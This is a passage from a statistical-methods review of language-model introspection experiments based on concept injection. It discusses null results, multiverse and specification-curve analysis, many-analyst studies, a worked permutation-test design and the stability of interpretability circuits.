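Ferrara's Open-Weight Masked Introspection (OWMI), published in August 2026, is the largest study with a null result. It includes more than 78,000 measurements on eight open models. The yes-or-no answers separated altered runs from sham runs with an AUROC of about 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing, but that figure comes from 11,216 pairs of trials on only two of the models, 7,570 from Qwen2.5-7B and 3,646 from Mistral 7B.

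An ordinary significance test can't establish that an effect is absent, because a small or noisy study will also fail to find one. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher names a margin *δ* that is too small to matter, and the data must rule out both an AUROC of 0.5 + *δ* or higher and one of 0.5 − *δ* or lower. Ferrara fixed no margin in advance and instead reported the smallest one that the data support:

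*δ* = |AUROC − 0.5| + *z* · (standard error)

At the 5% level, *z* is 1.645 and the smallest margin is 0.0011. At *p* < 0.0001, the smallest margin is 0.0015. It is usually better to choose the margin before seeing the result, since a researcher who has seen it may be tempted to call any remaining effect negligible. The order makes little difference here because any sensible margin would be much wider than 0.0015. For example, a model that detected 20% of changes with no false positives would have an AUROC of 0.60.

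The precision is also misleading because the margin allows only for sampling error. Counting unusable answers as no detection lowered *d*′ in these same pairs to −0.122, which corresponds very roughly to an AUROC of 0.48. That one scoring decision shifted the result by more than ten times the margin. The data rule out a useful ability to answer the question in these two models, but they do not bound that ability to within a fraction of a percentage point.

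#### Could the study have found anything?

A null result means little if the experiment would have missed a real ability. Ferrara checked for this in two ways. One was to test a known positive, a system that has the ability. Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 400 random vectors and tested it with 100 new ones. The model made no errors, so the questions, answer format and scoring can register a detection.

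This check has two weaknesses. First, the fine-tuned model had learned to detect when a random vector replaced some of its activations, whereas the main experiment rescaled activations. *Steering Awareness* found that a trained detector can work for one kind of vector and miss another. Second, the fine-tuned model was nearly perfect at detection, so the pipeline might still miss a much weaker ability.

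The other check was a simple classifier trained on the activations. It distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, and made no errors when it read later layers. Ferrara concludes that the information is present but gets lost on the way to the answer. That is possible, but the classifier had labelled examples to learn from and the model had none. Rubin and colleagues could read the location of an injection from a network with random weights, which had no way to turn that trace into a report. The classifier shows that there was something to detect, but not whether a model without such training can use it.

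#### How far the null reaches

The study is only indirect evidence about concept injection, because Ferrara injected no concepts. A model that can detect "bread" where it doesn't belong might not be able to detect that some of its activations are larger than usual.

All the models got the same system prompt, which told them to act as a careful introspection assistant and answer only in a fixed data format. *Latent Introspection* raised Qwen's yes rate from 0.3% to 39.9% by adding a document, so a single prompt can't show that an ability is missing. One model, Qwen3-14B, dropped out because its reasoning used up the 128 tokens allowed for the answer, leaving 5 usable answers in 384 trials. Ferrara rightly treats that as a failure to elicit an answer rather than a failure to introspect.

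The choice of layer is also a problem. The test of all eight models used layer 16, which is 57% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B but only 33% of the way through the 48-layer DeepSeek model. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found no successes at a similar depth in Gemma 3 27B (layer 21, or 34%). Ferrara varied the layer in further experiments, which also included single attention heads and SAE features, and again found nothing, but those experiments covered only three models.

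For the six models outside the large experiment, Ferrara used two questions from each of 12 benchmarks and obtained between 10 and 88 usable pairs per model. That is enough to notice a large effect, but not to exclude a detection rate of 2% or 3%. A model with Opus 4.1's success rate would make about 18 correct detections in 88 pairs, and none of the six came close to separating the conditions that well.

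#### The confidence signal

The drop in Qwen2.5-7B's confidence after an intervention gave an AUROC of 0.647, although the model's yes-or-no answer never varied. This result also came from a search, since Ferrara picked it out as the largest of eight such results, but it still looks solid. The 95% interval of 0.572 to 0.723 implies a p-value of about 0.0001, or 0.001 after a Bonferroni correction for eight models, and the result barely changed when Ferrara scored the unusable answers differently. The interval is probably somewhat too narrow because it treats repeated trials on the same 24 questions as independent.

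Nobody has confirmed the signal on fresh questions, and a general loss of confidence under disturbance would produce it without any self-knowledge. Even so, the signal undermines the broadest reading of the null result, that the models cannot introspect at all. Under Ferrara's rules for interpreting the results, a failure to beat the sham runs does not justify saying that a model lacks all introspective access. The abstract's phrase "the inability of current open-weight models to introspect" goes further than the evidence.

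### What each kind of claim owes the reader

Researchers who claim that a model can report its states should state how many layers, strengths, prompts and concepts they tried, what rule they used to choose the best setting, and what they discarded. They should take the headline figure from the confirmation data and report beside it each control's score at the chosen setting and at the control's own best setting. If they also want to say how often the model succeeds, they need a sample of concepts that they did not screen for success, and results from the whole range of settings.

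Researchers who claim that a model lacks an ability should search widely enough to have found it, and state the smallest effect they could have detected. Suppose they want to rule out a detection rate of 5% or more at any of 35 settings. If one setting did have such a rate, its chance of producing no yes in 59 trials would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So 59 trials at each setting, about 2,000 in all, are enough if none produces a yes. The researchers don't need to correct for the number of settings, as they would for a positive claim, because they would miss the ability only through bad luck at the particular setting where it exists. The result still covers only the prompts they used.

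They should also use the same kind of intervention to test a known positive that is about as weak as the ability they say is absent. Rivera and Africa's experiments suggest a way to make one. When they scaled the trained changes to Gemma 2 9B's weights down to 70%, the model's detection rate fell from 95% to 77%, and at 50% it fell to 43%. An experimenter could keep reducing the scale until the model detects only 5% or 10% of injections, and then check whether the experiment still picks up the ability.

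## Multiverse analysis: what it is and what it has shown

Multiverse analysis is the first of psychology's two remedies for forking paths. Researchers run and report every defensible version of a study, where each version, called a specification, is one complete set of choices. The name comes from a 2016 paper by Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Vanpaemel, who used the method to criticise a published study. Other researchers have since used it to defend their own findings or to settle open questions. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* (2026), Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman think the method works best as criticism.

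### One fertility study, 330 analyses

Steegen and colleagues chose the study by Durante and colleagues on the menstrual cycle and voting, which Gelman and Loken had used as an example of forking paths. Durante's team surveyed 275 women and then another 502. They reported that single women were less religious and more liberal when fertile, and that women in relationships showed the opposite pattern.

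To get from the questionnaires to that result, the team had to make several choices:

- which days of the cycle count as fertile (five options)
- how to estimate the start of the next period (two options in the first survey, three in the second)
- who counts as single (three options)
- whether to leave out women with irregular cycles, and how to identify them (three options)
- whether to leave out women who were unsure of their dates (two options)

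Where possible, Steegen and colleagues took the alternatives from other papers by Durante and her collaborators, who therefore have little reason to call them unreasonable. The alternatives give 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations for the first survey and 270 for the second. In each survey, 60 combinations are inconsistent, for example because they use a woman's own estimate of her cycle length for one step and a calculated length for another. Excluding these leaves 120 specifications for the first survey and 210 for the second.

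| Outcome | Original p-value | Specifications with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, first survey | 0.012 | 6% (7 of 120) |
| Religiosity, second survey | 0.004 | 42% (88 of 210) |
| Economic attitudes | Not significant | 8% |
| Social attitudes | 0.001 | 49% |
| Voting preference | 0.004 | 46% |
| Donation preference | 0.002 | 57% |

The 6% in the first row is about what chance would produce on average if fertility had no effect. Interpreting the rows near 50% requires knowing which choices matter. For social attitudes, the result depends almost entirely on how the analysis classifies women who described themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner". Nearly all of the 70 specifications that count them as single, as Durante's team did, are significant, but none of the 70 that count them as being in a relationship is.

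The analysis also shows how to improve the study. A clearer question about relationships would remove that choice and cut the number of specifications to 40 and 70. The results for voting and donations had no such simple pattern, and any of the choices could change them.

### Specification curves and the shuffling test

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who had measured the effect of flexible analysis in *False-Positive Psychology*, developed a version of multiverse analysis with a statistical test. In *Specification Curve* (preprint 2015, published 2020), they demonstrate it on a study that found that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously.

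They begin by listing the reasonable specifications, which are those that fit the theory, are statistically valid and do not merely repeat another one. Using log(*x* + 1) and log(*x* + 1.1) as separate specifications, for example, would count the same analysis twice. For the hurricane data, they varied which storms to leave out, how to measure the femininity of a name, which other variables to control for, which kind of regression to use and what form the effect should take. This gave 1,728 specifications.

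They then run all of them and plot the estimates from lowest to highest. Marks below each estimate show the choices that produced it, so a reader can see whether, say, all the high estimates come from one way of treating outliers. The journal had printed four letters criticizing the hurricane study, each arguing for a different analysis. Across all 1,728 analyses, the estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more when a hurricane had a feminine name. Most were positive, but only 37 were significant.

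The last step tests the curve as a whole. If feminine names had no effect and every test were valid, 5% of the specifications, or about 86, would be significant on average. But all the specifications use the same storms, so their results are correlated. By chance, hundreds might be significant in one data set and none in another, so comparing a single data set's count with 86 is a poor test of whether names have an effect.

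The solution is to shuffle the names among the hurricanes. This breaks any link between name and deaths but leaves everything else in the data as it was, including the overlap between specifications. The researchers run all 1,728 analyses on the shuffled data, count the significant ones, and repeat this many times:

p = (shuffled data sets with at least as many significant results as the real data) / (all shuffled data sets)

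For example, if 300 of 1,000 shuffled data sets had 37 or more significant results, p would be 0.30. Researchers can also use the median estimate instead of the count. The shuffled data sets show what the same specifications and summary would produce if the names had no effect. The test stays valid even when the assumptions of an individual regression fail, as long as any hurricane could have received any of the names. For data without random assignment, they recommend a related method based on resampling.

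The hurricane finding was not robust. Of two findings from an experiment on racial discrimination in hiring, one was robust and the other was weak.

Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multicurious*, their guide to the method, that the significance test for the curve checks whether the results are more extreme than they would be if the effect were zero in every specification. A low p-value can therefore occur when there is a real effect in some specifications and none in the others. It also doesn't show why the effect exists, since a confound that is present in the real data and disappears when the labels are shuffled will produce a low p-value too.

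### Robustness tables, ablations and sweeps

Several familiar practices also involve running an analysis more than once.

| Practice | What researchers vary | What they usually report |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness table | A few alternatives of their own choosing | Those alternatives, beside the main result |
| Ablation | One component at a time, by removing it | How much worse the system performs |
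| Hyperparameter sweep | The settings of a system, often in combination | The best setting |
| Multiverse analysis | Every defensible choice, in combination | All the results |
| Specification curve | The same | All the results in order, with a test of the whole curve |

A robustness table leaves room for selection, because the researcher decides which alternatives the reader sees. An ablation, common in machine learning, instead tests what a component contributes to a system by removing it. Researchers don't regard the system without the component as an equally good version.

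Changing one choice at a time also misses most of the combinations. Of the 209 consistent alternatives to the original analysis of Durante's second survey, only ten differ from it in a single choice. If an effect disappears only when two choices change together, none of those ten will show this.

A sweep over layers and injection strengths can involve the same computation as part of a multiverse analysis. They differ in what the researcher does with the results, and in whether the researcher also varies choices that a sweep normally holds fixed, such as the rule for counting a success.

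### One data set, many analysts

The researcher who lists the specifications for a multiverse may overlook an option that others would have used. A many-analyst study avoids this by giving several researchers the same data and question and letting each choose an analysis. It covers fewer combinations than a multiverse, but each is one that a researcher actually chose.

The largest such study so far is by Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. They took one claim from each of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 and gave each claim and its original data to at least five analysts. The 457 analysts carried out 504 re-analyses.

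Of these, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Agreement on the size of the effect was much lower. The researchers measured size with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group means in units of standard deviation, and counted two results as the same if they differed by no more than 0.05. With that limit, 34% of the re-analyses matched the original, and with a limit of 0.20, 57% did.

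Every analyst agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half agreed for 80, so the count depends heavily on how much agreement is required. Unanimous agreement was also more common than the 74% would suggest, since five analysts who each agreed independently with a probability of 0.74 would all agree on only about 22% of claims. Disagreement was therefore concentrated in certain studies. Nearly half of the experiments had unanimous support, compared with less than a third of the observational studies, in which researchers usually have more variables to choose from.

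The average effect also shrank, from a *d* of 0.73 in the original reports to 0.49 in the re-analyses. Both used the same data, so new samples can't explain the drop. The original researchers may have preferred analyses that gave larger effects, or the re-analysts may have preferred ones that gave smaller effects, but Aczel and colleagues can't tell which. They found no sign that less expert analysts caused the disagreement, but most of the analysts rated their own expertise highly, so the effect of expertise is hard to test.

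Other features of the design could have biased the results in either direction. The analysts had read the original papers, which may have led them to favour the published method, though some may have wanted to find something new. Aczel and colleagues excluded studies whose results could not be reproduced with the original method, so the sample was probably more reliable than the literature as a whole. They also suspect, but could not check, that vaguely worded claims led analysts to test different things.

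### Six matches out of 3,072

The most extreme result comes from software engineering. In *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, Cassee and Feldt (2025) re-analysed an earlier study, led by Cassee, of 685 open-source projects that had adopted continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests each change to a program. Cassee's team had concluded that after adoption, developers discussed each other's code less but revised it as much as before.

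The method fits one trend line to the months before the adoption and another to the months after. Researchers must choose how many time periods to use, how long each should be, how many days to skip around the adoption date, and how to average and round the data. Cassee and Feldt varied nine such decisions, which gave 3,072 specifications. Only six, or 0.2%, reproduced the original result. In about a third, at least one of the original claims lost its support. In another third, at least one result contradicted the original, and in the rest at least one statistical model could not be fitted.

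The 0.2% reflects a very strict definition of a match. A specification had to reproduce the sign and significance of all 12 coefficients describing the effect of the adoption, three for each of the study's four outcomes. If each coefficient had matched independently in 60% of specifications, all 12 would have matched in 0.2%. A result also counted as contradictory if a coefficient was significant where the original's was not. For each of the two measures of discussion alone, about 20% of specifications matched the original and few contradicted it.

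Another reason not to rely on the number six is that all six matches used 45-day periods, while the original study used 30-day periods. So either the 3,072 specifications did not include the exact original analysis, or running it again did not give the published result. Cassee and Feldt don't discuss this discrepancy, but it doesn't affect their finding about which decisions matter, since that compares the specifications with one another. Changing only the period length moved the result into a different category in 86.3% of cases. Even changing how many digits they rounded the data to made a difference in 2%.

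### Three studies in computational social science

Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, applied the method to three published studies and got a more mixed picture.

The first study had found that news outlets report more on China if their country trades more with it. Linde and colleagues tried 144 specifications, varying choices such as the keywords, the statistical model and the measure of trade. Every estimate they could compute was positive, and about two thirds were larger than the original estimate. Almost all the intervals that included zero came from specifications that used exports instead of imports and required at least ten keywords in an article.

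The second was about friendships in primary school classrooms, and its two hypotheses were tested over 324 specifications. The finding that helpful children have more friends held in all but five, but the finding that children befriend others who are about as helpful as themselves held in only 47. The latter held more often with the original measure of similarity, but still in only 41 of 162 specifications.

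That low share does not necessarily mean the effect is absent. The analysis needs a separate network model for each classroom, and many fail. The original researchers got usable models for 12 of 34 classrooms, and some specifications had as few as three. With fewer classrooms, the estimates are less precise and a real effect is more likely to miss significance.

#### Swapping the language model

In the third study, the original researchers had used a language model to find sentences in which German politicians express warmth and concern for others. They found more of these sentences from left-leaning parties. The model served much the same purpose as the grader in an injection experiment. The researchers chose DeepSeek-V3 because its results agreed best with those of human coders.

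Linde and colleagues tried four models that they could run themselves, along with older text-classification methods. They did not re-run DeepSeek-V3 because they regard results from a model hosted elsewhere as impossible to reproduce. They also varied the prompts, training data, sample of sentences and statistical analysis, for a total of 960 specifications.

Most estimates pointed in the same direction as the original, but their size depended on the model. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 gave much lower estimates than the other methods. Gemma 3 failed to return a usable answer for less than 1% of the texts, whereas Teuken, a European model, failed on more than half in every specification. The failures were spread unevenly across the parties, so they could have distorted the comparison between left and right. A published study that used only one model would normally not reveal any of this.

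### Specifications that answer different questions

The main objection to multiverse analysis is that it can mix up different questions. A study's estimand is the exact quantity it is meant to estimate. If two specifications have different estimands, there is no reason to expect their results to agree, and a difference is not a sign of fragility.

Poor specifications cause a similar problem. Suppose ten sound specifications all show an effect. Adding 90 others that measure the outcome too poorly to detect the effect lowers the share in favour from 100% to 10%. If the ten sound ones instead show no effect, and the other 90 show one only because they all fail to control for the same confound, then 90% of the specifications support an effect that doesn't exist.

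Rohrer and colleagues describe a dispute of this kind. Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran an enormous number of models on questions in political science and concluded that the results varied widely. Auspurg replied that many of those models are unjustified once the estimand is clear, and that they had produced much of the variation. Auspurg and Brüderl had earlier made the same criticism of a well-known study in which 29 teams analysed one data set and disagreed. When Auspurg and Brüderl kept only the analyses that plausibly had the same estimand, the disagreement shrank considerably.

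#### Equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain choices

In 2021, Del Giudice and Gangestad proposed a way to decide which options belong together in a multiverse. They sort choices into three types, according to whether the options measure the same thing, estimate the same effect and do so with similar precision. Short and colleagues explain that it isn't enough for each option to be defensible, because a reviewer might accept either of two options on its own even though one could be better than the other or measure something else.

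| Type of choice | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent: researchers have no reason to prefer one option | Whether to leave out news outlets with fewer than 1,000 articles | Combine the options in one multiverse |
| Non-equivalent: one option is better, or the options have different estimands | Whether to score a task by the share of correct answers or by *d*′ | Drop the worse option, or analyse the options separately |
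| Uncertain: researchers can't tell which of these applies | Whether to control for a variable that may be a cause or a consequence | Analyse the options separately, or combine them only for exploration |

Linde and colleagues followed this advice in the study of German politicians. One of their statistical models compared party averages and the other used the individual sentences. Because the models have different estimands, the researchers drew a separate curve for each.

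The scheme is sensible, but Rohrer and colleagues doubt that it will settle many arguments. Whether two options are equivalent depends on what the researcher knows about the subject and about statistics, and in the social sciences the answer will often be "uncertain". A researcher who has already seen the results could also declare two options equivalent to suit the conclusion. For example, two groups drew specification curves from the same three data sets on teenagers and screens. Orben and Przybylski found only a small association between digital technology use and well-being. Twenge and colleagues chose different specifications, looked at girls and social media, and found a substantial association.

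#### The reply

Rohrer and colleagues accept the objection when researchers use a multiverse to estimate an effect, but reply that it is much weaker when the purpose is disclosure or criticism. If researchers could have switched to a different estimand without telling anyone, the estimand is a forking path, and a critic is right to include it. The alternatives only have to be reasonable, so the critic doesn't need to know which analyses the researchers tried or guess what they would have done with other data.

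This reply works best if the researcher reports the results separately for each choice. A reader who thinks one way of coding relationships is wrong can then ignore the specifications that use it and look at the rest, which isn't possible with only an overall percentage.

The work that a multiverse analysis takes is becoming less of an obstacle. Jessica Hullman, in *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, a blog post about the paper, points out that an AI agent can already take a published paper, find the decisions in it and vary them. But she sees no reason researchers should agree more easily on a set of specifications than on a single analysis. Cheap computing makes it easier to add both good and bad specifications.

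### What a share of specifications means

A statement such as "49% of specifications were significant" describes the specifications that were run. It does not mean the effect has a 49% chance of being real, because nobody drew the specifications at random from a population of correct analyses. Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, also do not interpret these frequencies directly as probabilities.

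In the fertility study, 49% of the specifications for social attitudes, or about 103 of 210, gave a significant result. None of the 70 that put dating women in the relationship group did. With the same data, excluding those 70 would raise the share to 74% (103 of 140), and accepting only those 70 would lower it to 0%.

Options that hardly differ distort the share in another way. Linde and colleagues imagine a million specifications that each average the same billion numbers but leave out a different one close to the average. The results would agree almost perfectly, but only because nothing important changed between specifications. Short and colleagues recommend measuring how similar the processed data sets are, so that readers can tell this kind of agreement from real robustness.

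The share of significant results also depends on precision. If an analysis has an 80% chance of detecting an effect, halving the data lowers that chance to about 51%, although the effect is the same size. A strict rule for excluding participants can therefore lower the share without casting doubt on the effect. Plotting each estimate with its interval helps show when this has happened.

Short and colleagues suggest reading the results as a set of possibilities. If every specification is justified, a careful researcher could have reported any of the results, however rare. On that reading, the range of estimates and the choices responsible for it matter more than the share of specifications that give a particular result. A single contrary result deserves attention if its specification is as good as the others, but not if that specification is clearly worse.

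Even when 100% of specifications support a conclusion, this shows only that the conclusion does not depend on the choices the researchers varied. A confound that affects every specification, such as a general push towards answering yes, would leave that share at 100%.

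## A multiverse analysis of an injection experiment, worked through

No published injection experiment seems to have varied the layer, strength, prompt, duration and scoring rule all at once. The design below, which is only an illustration, varies all five. It assumes an open model whose activations and logits the experimenter can read.

### The quantity to estimate

The experimenter first fixes the estimand, which here is the rate of yes answers to the question about injected thoughts, minus the rate for a matched control question under the same injection:

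*D*(*s*) = P(yes | injection at *s*, real question) − P(yes | injection at *s*, control question)

The setting *s* is one combination of layer, strength, prompt and duration.

The control question should have the same form as the real one. If the real prompt says that a researcher injects thoughts on half the trials, the control prompt could say that the researcher transmits images on half the trials, then ask whether the model sees an image and, if so, what it shows. The right answer to the control question is always no. Without an injection, the model should also be about as sure of its answer to the control question as of its answer to the real one. So the experimenter writes a dozen candidate control questions for each prompt, measures the gap between the yes and no logits without an injection, and keeps the candidates whose gap is within half a logit of the real question's.

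If an injection pushes both answers towards yes by the same amount, a starting difference of half a logit between them can still produce a gap of up to 12 percentage points when the yes rates are near 50%. With a tolerance of 0.1 logits, the largest such gap is 2.5 points.

Subtracting a control can change a result considerably. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections at layer 30. On a control question at the same layer and a strength of 6, it answered in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. Subtracting this rate leaves about 25 percentage points, but the figure is rough because the 53.9% is an average over five strengths and the two questions may have had different baseline rates.

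*D* can also be too low. A model that notices a disturbance but mistakes it for an image will say yes to the control question, which lowers *D*.

### Sorting the choices

| Choice | Options in this design | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 8, evenly spaced | Map |
| Injection strength | 5, as multiples of the typical activation length | Map |
| Prompt | Lindsey's original, a sceptical version, a version with a document about introspection, a question about "anything unusual" | Combine the first three, analyse the last separately |
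| Duration | Ends before the question, or continues to the end of the answer | Analyse separately |
| Success criterion | First word is yes, grader judges the answer to be a yes, yes with the right concept | Combine the first two, analyse the last separately |
| Garbled answers | Drop them, or count them as no | Combine, and report how many there are |

The effect should vary with layer and strength, as a drug's effect varies with dose, and averaging over all the settings would obscure that variation. The experimenter therefore reports *D* for each of the 40 combinations of layer and strength, with the two yes rates beside it. A real ability will probably appear in a group of neighbouring combinations. If a gap at one strength closes at the next because the control yes rate rises to match, a general drift towards yes is the likelier explanation.

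The experimenter has to judge whether a new option for the prompt or the success criterion changes the question being tested. The first three prompts all ask about injected thoughts, but a model asked whether it notices "anything unusual" could say yes for many other reasons. Naming the concept takes more than detecting it, so that criterion needs a separate multiverse analysis.

The two durations also support different claims. Ferrara points out that an injection still active during the question can change how the model encodes it, so that the model answers a slightly different question. Ending the injection before the question begins rules this out.

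Two careful experimenters could use different graders or exclusion rules and still mean to measure the same thing, but these options are only nearly equivalent. At high injection strengths most answers may be garbled, and the two exclusion rules will then give very different rates. Percentages and logits are also nearly equivalent options if the control question starts from about the same baseline as the real one.

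### What it would cost

The experiment has three arms. In the first, the model answers the real question after concept vectors are injected. In the second, it answers the control question after the same injections. In the third, it answers the real question after random vectors of the same length are injected, to test whether it detects concepts more readily than other disturbances.

- 8 layers × 5 strengths × 4 prompts × 2 durations = 320 run settings
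- 320 settings × 50 concepts = 16,000 runs per arm
- 16,000 runs × 3 arms = 48,000 runs
- 320 settings × 3 criteria × 2 exclusion rules = 1,920 specifications

The same answers can be re-scored under each criterion and exclusion rule, so these choices need no new runs. Adding a second grader would double the number of specifications to 3,840 and require only more grading.

Sham runs don't depend on the layer, strength or duration, so doing 300 for each of the eight combinations of prompt and question adds only 2,400 runs.

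The total is within the range of existing work. Lederman and Mahowald's main sweep on Qwen took 61,575 runs. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how to choose layers for steering, gives a figure of 992,000 forward passes per configuration for trying all 4,960 combinations of three layers. (A forward pass is one run of the model's computation.) Reading only the first word of each answer from the logits takes 48,000 passes, about a twentieth as many. Writing out 100 tokens per answer takes up to 4.8 million, though each of these passes needs less computation because it processes only one new token.

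With 50 runs per cell, the estimate for any single cell is imprecise. If the model answers yes to the real question in 20% of runs and to the control question in 5%, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly ±13 points.

### Testing the whole map

With so many specifications, some will show a gap by luck. The experimenter can test for this by swapping labels, much as Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the names of hurricanes:

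1. For each concept, subtract the yes answers to the control question from the yes answers to the real question at every setting.
2. Average over the concepts and record the largest gap anywhere on the map.
3. Toss a coin for each concept. If it lands heads, exchange the labels "real" and "control" for that concept at every setting.
4. Record the largest gap on the new map, wherever it is.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 another 9,998 times.

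The p-value is then:

p = (1 + swapped maps whose largest gap is at least the observed one) / (1 + all swapped maps)

If the injection affects both questions alike, the labels are arbitrary and the real map should look like the swapped ones. The test also searches each swapped map for its best cell, so it compares the real map's best cell with other best cells, as a matched null does.

The search should cover every specification that the experimenter would have accepted as the main result. For detecting an injected thought, that means three prompts, two criteria, two exclusion rules and 40 cells, or 480 specifications for each duration. The experimenter should leave out cells with few usable answers, because a gap based on five answers can easily be the largest. One possible rule is to require at least 50 usable answers out of the 100 to the two questions, a total that doesn't change when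 the labels are swapped.

#### A small example

Suppose an experimenter injects six concepts at three layers and asks each question ten times per concept and layer. These invented numbers are the yes answers to the real question minus those to the control question:

| Concept | Layer 20 | Layer 40 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | +6 | −7 | +2 |
| Dust | +5 | +4 | −6 |
| Milk | +4 | −5 | +5 |
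| Sadness | +3 | +2 | −4 |
| Origami | +2 | +6 | +3 |
| Poetry | −1 | −3 | +1 |
| **Total** | **+19** | **−3** | **+1** |

Swapping the labels for a concept reverses the signs in its row. Six concepts allow only 2⁶ = 64 patterns of swaps, so the experimenter can check them all instead of sampling them at random. Layer 20's total is 19 or more in two of them, the original pattern and the one that swaps only poetry, which gives 21. If the experimenter had planned to look only at layer 20, the p-value would be 2/64, or about 0.03.

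But the experimenter picked layer 20 because it had the largest total, so the p-value must count every pattern in which any layer reaches 19 or more. Layer 40 does so in four other patterns, including the one that swaps bread, milk and poetry, where its total is 27. Layer 60 does so in two more. The largest total is therefore at least 19 in eight of the 64 patterns, and the p-value is 0.125.

#### Why runs that share a concept are not independent

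Suppose the 19 extra yes answers at layer 20 come from 29 yes answers in 60 to the real question and 10 in 60 to the control question. A standard test that treats all 120 answers as independent gives a p-value of about 0.0001, compared with 0.03 from swapping whole concepts at that layer. The p-values differ partly because six concepts can't produce one below 1/64, and partly because the standard test counts ten answers about bread as ten separate pieces of evidence. If the bread vector pushes answers to the real question towards yes more than answers to the control question, it will do so in all ten. Concepts do differ widely, since Gemma3-27B detected some almost every time and others never.

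In the full design, each concept contributes 320 runs to an arm. If two runs with the same concept have a correlation of just 0.1, the average over the map is only as precise as it would be with this many independent runs:

16,000 / (1 + 319 × 0.1) ≈ 486

Adding concepts therefore helps more than adding runs per concept.

Swapping a concept's labels at all settings together preserves this dependence. Swapping them separately would treat the settings as unrelated, which would usually make the test too strict for the best cell and much too lenient for the average over the map.

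*Latent Introspection* contains the nearest precedent. Many of its 24 prompts share a description of the experiment or a document, so they are not independent either. The researchers tested the correlation between detection and naming across prompts by reordering the four descriptions and the six documents as whole blocks, in all 4! × 6! = 17,280 ways. The resulting p-value was 0.007.

A low p-value from the label swap shows only that the injection affects the two questions differently. A poorly matched control question would also produce a low p-value, so the size of the gap matters too. With a tolerance of half a logit, a gap under 12 points could come entirely from the mismatch.

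### Finding the choices that matter

Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, offer a way to measure how much each choice affects the result. Researchers often fit a regression to the results of a multiverse and read the importance of each choice from the coefficients, but Rewolinski and colleagues show that such models can fit badly. Their method, DECIDE, compares only specifications that differ in a single choice:

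importance of a choice = summary, over all combinations of the other choices, of the spread in results when only that choice changes

The researcher decides how to measure the spread, for example as the range or the variance, and whether to summarise it by the average or the maximum.

In the injection design, the exclusion rule has two options, so DECIDE compares 960 pairs of specifications. Suppose switching the rule changes *D* by 1 point in 950 pairs and by 40 points in the other ten. The rule then determines the result at a few settings, probably those with the strongest injections. The maximum change of 40 points reveals this, while the average of 1.4 points makes the rule look harmless.

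Chance also contributes to the spread, more so between layers than between exclusion rules, because each layer has its own runs while the two exclusion rules re-score the same answers. If the true yes rate were 20% for both questions at every layer, and all runs were independent, the eight estimates of *D* would still span about 23 points on average. To find out how much of the spread is due to chance, the experimenter can shuffle the layer labels within each concept and recalculate it.

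### How close existing sweeps come

Hahami and colleagues ran control questions in all 40 cells of their grid, so their published results come close to mapping *D* for one small model.

Lederman and Mahowald used far more concepts and a wider range of control prompts. But they asked their unrelated questions with only the ten concepts that the model had detected most often. Ten concepts are enough for a label-swap test, since they allow 1,024 patterns of swaps, but choosing them by their yes rates on the real question would bias the test.

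*Latent Introspection* covers the most prompts but tests each model at only one strength and one range of layers. Its results for random vectors also show why a control needs its own search. Over 16 prompts, concept vectors raised the probability of a yes by an average of 21.1 percentage points, and random vectors of equal length raised it by 0.24, a ratio of 88 to 1. With one of the prompts, though, concept vectors raised it by 45.1 points and random vectors by 10.9, a ratio of about 4 to 1.

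Ferrara varied both the duration of the intervention and the exclusion rule, and calculated intervals by resampling whole pairs of items, which allows for dependence between runs on the same item. But the comparison of durations used only 12 complete pairs per duration for Qwen and 10 for Mistral. Both models scored exactly at chance at each duration, which is weak evidence with so few pairs.

Rubin and colleagues tested several layers, strengths and training stages, but their sweep files contain only average accuracies, so nobody can run a label swap, which requires the answer on each trial. Publishing one row per trial, with the concept, setting, question and full answer, would let critics test specifications that the experimenters had not considered.

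### Unstable findings about circuits

Researchers who study the insides of models face the same problem when they look for circuits, the small sets of connections that produce a behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a circuit as an estimate that could have come out differently. They measured the overlap between two circuits as:

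overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

When they resampled the inputs and repeated the search, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561. Changing the search settings could reduce the overlap much further. They ran seven versions of the search on a small Llama model, using the task of predicting a year later than a given one. One version found a circuit of 10 connections that shared three with the 28-connection reference circuit, an overlap of 0.086. Both circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, with error rates of 0.20 and 0.19. Six of the seven versions had error rates that close, so choosing the most accurate circuit would not have settled which one was right.

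The overlap is low partly because these circuits are small, so a few different connections change the ratio a lot. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio also weights all connections equally, so it could be low even if a core of connections is stable and only minor ones change.

More data would reduce some of this instability, but perhaps not all of it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examined networks small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation, and found that several circuits could replicate the same behaviour and that a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. In such cases, more data can't single out one explanation. Extra trials in an injection experiment can't rule out a confound either.

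Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat the circuit search on at least 100 resampled data sets and report the average overlap between the resulting circuits, with 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also recommend varying the strength of the intervention. In GPT-2 small, the overlap varied most at one noise level, and a study that used only that level would have described the model poorly.

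### Who chooses the alternatives

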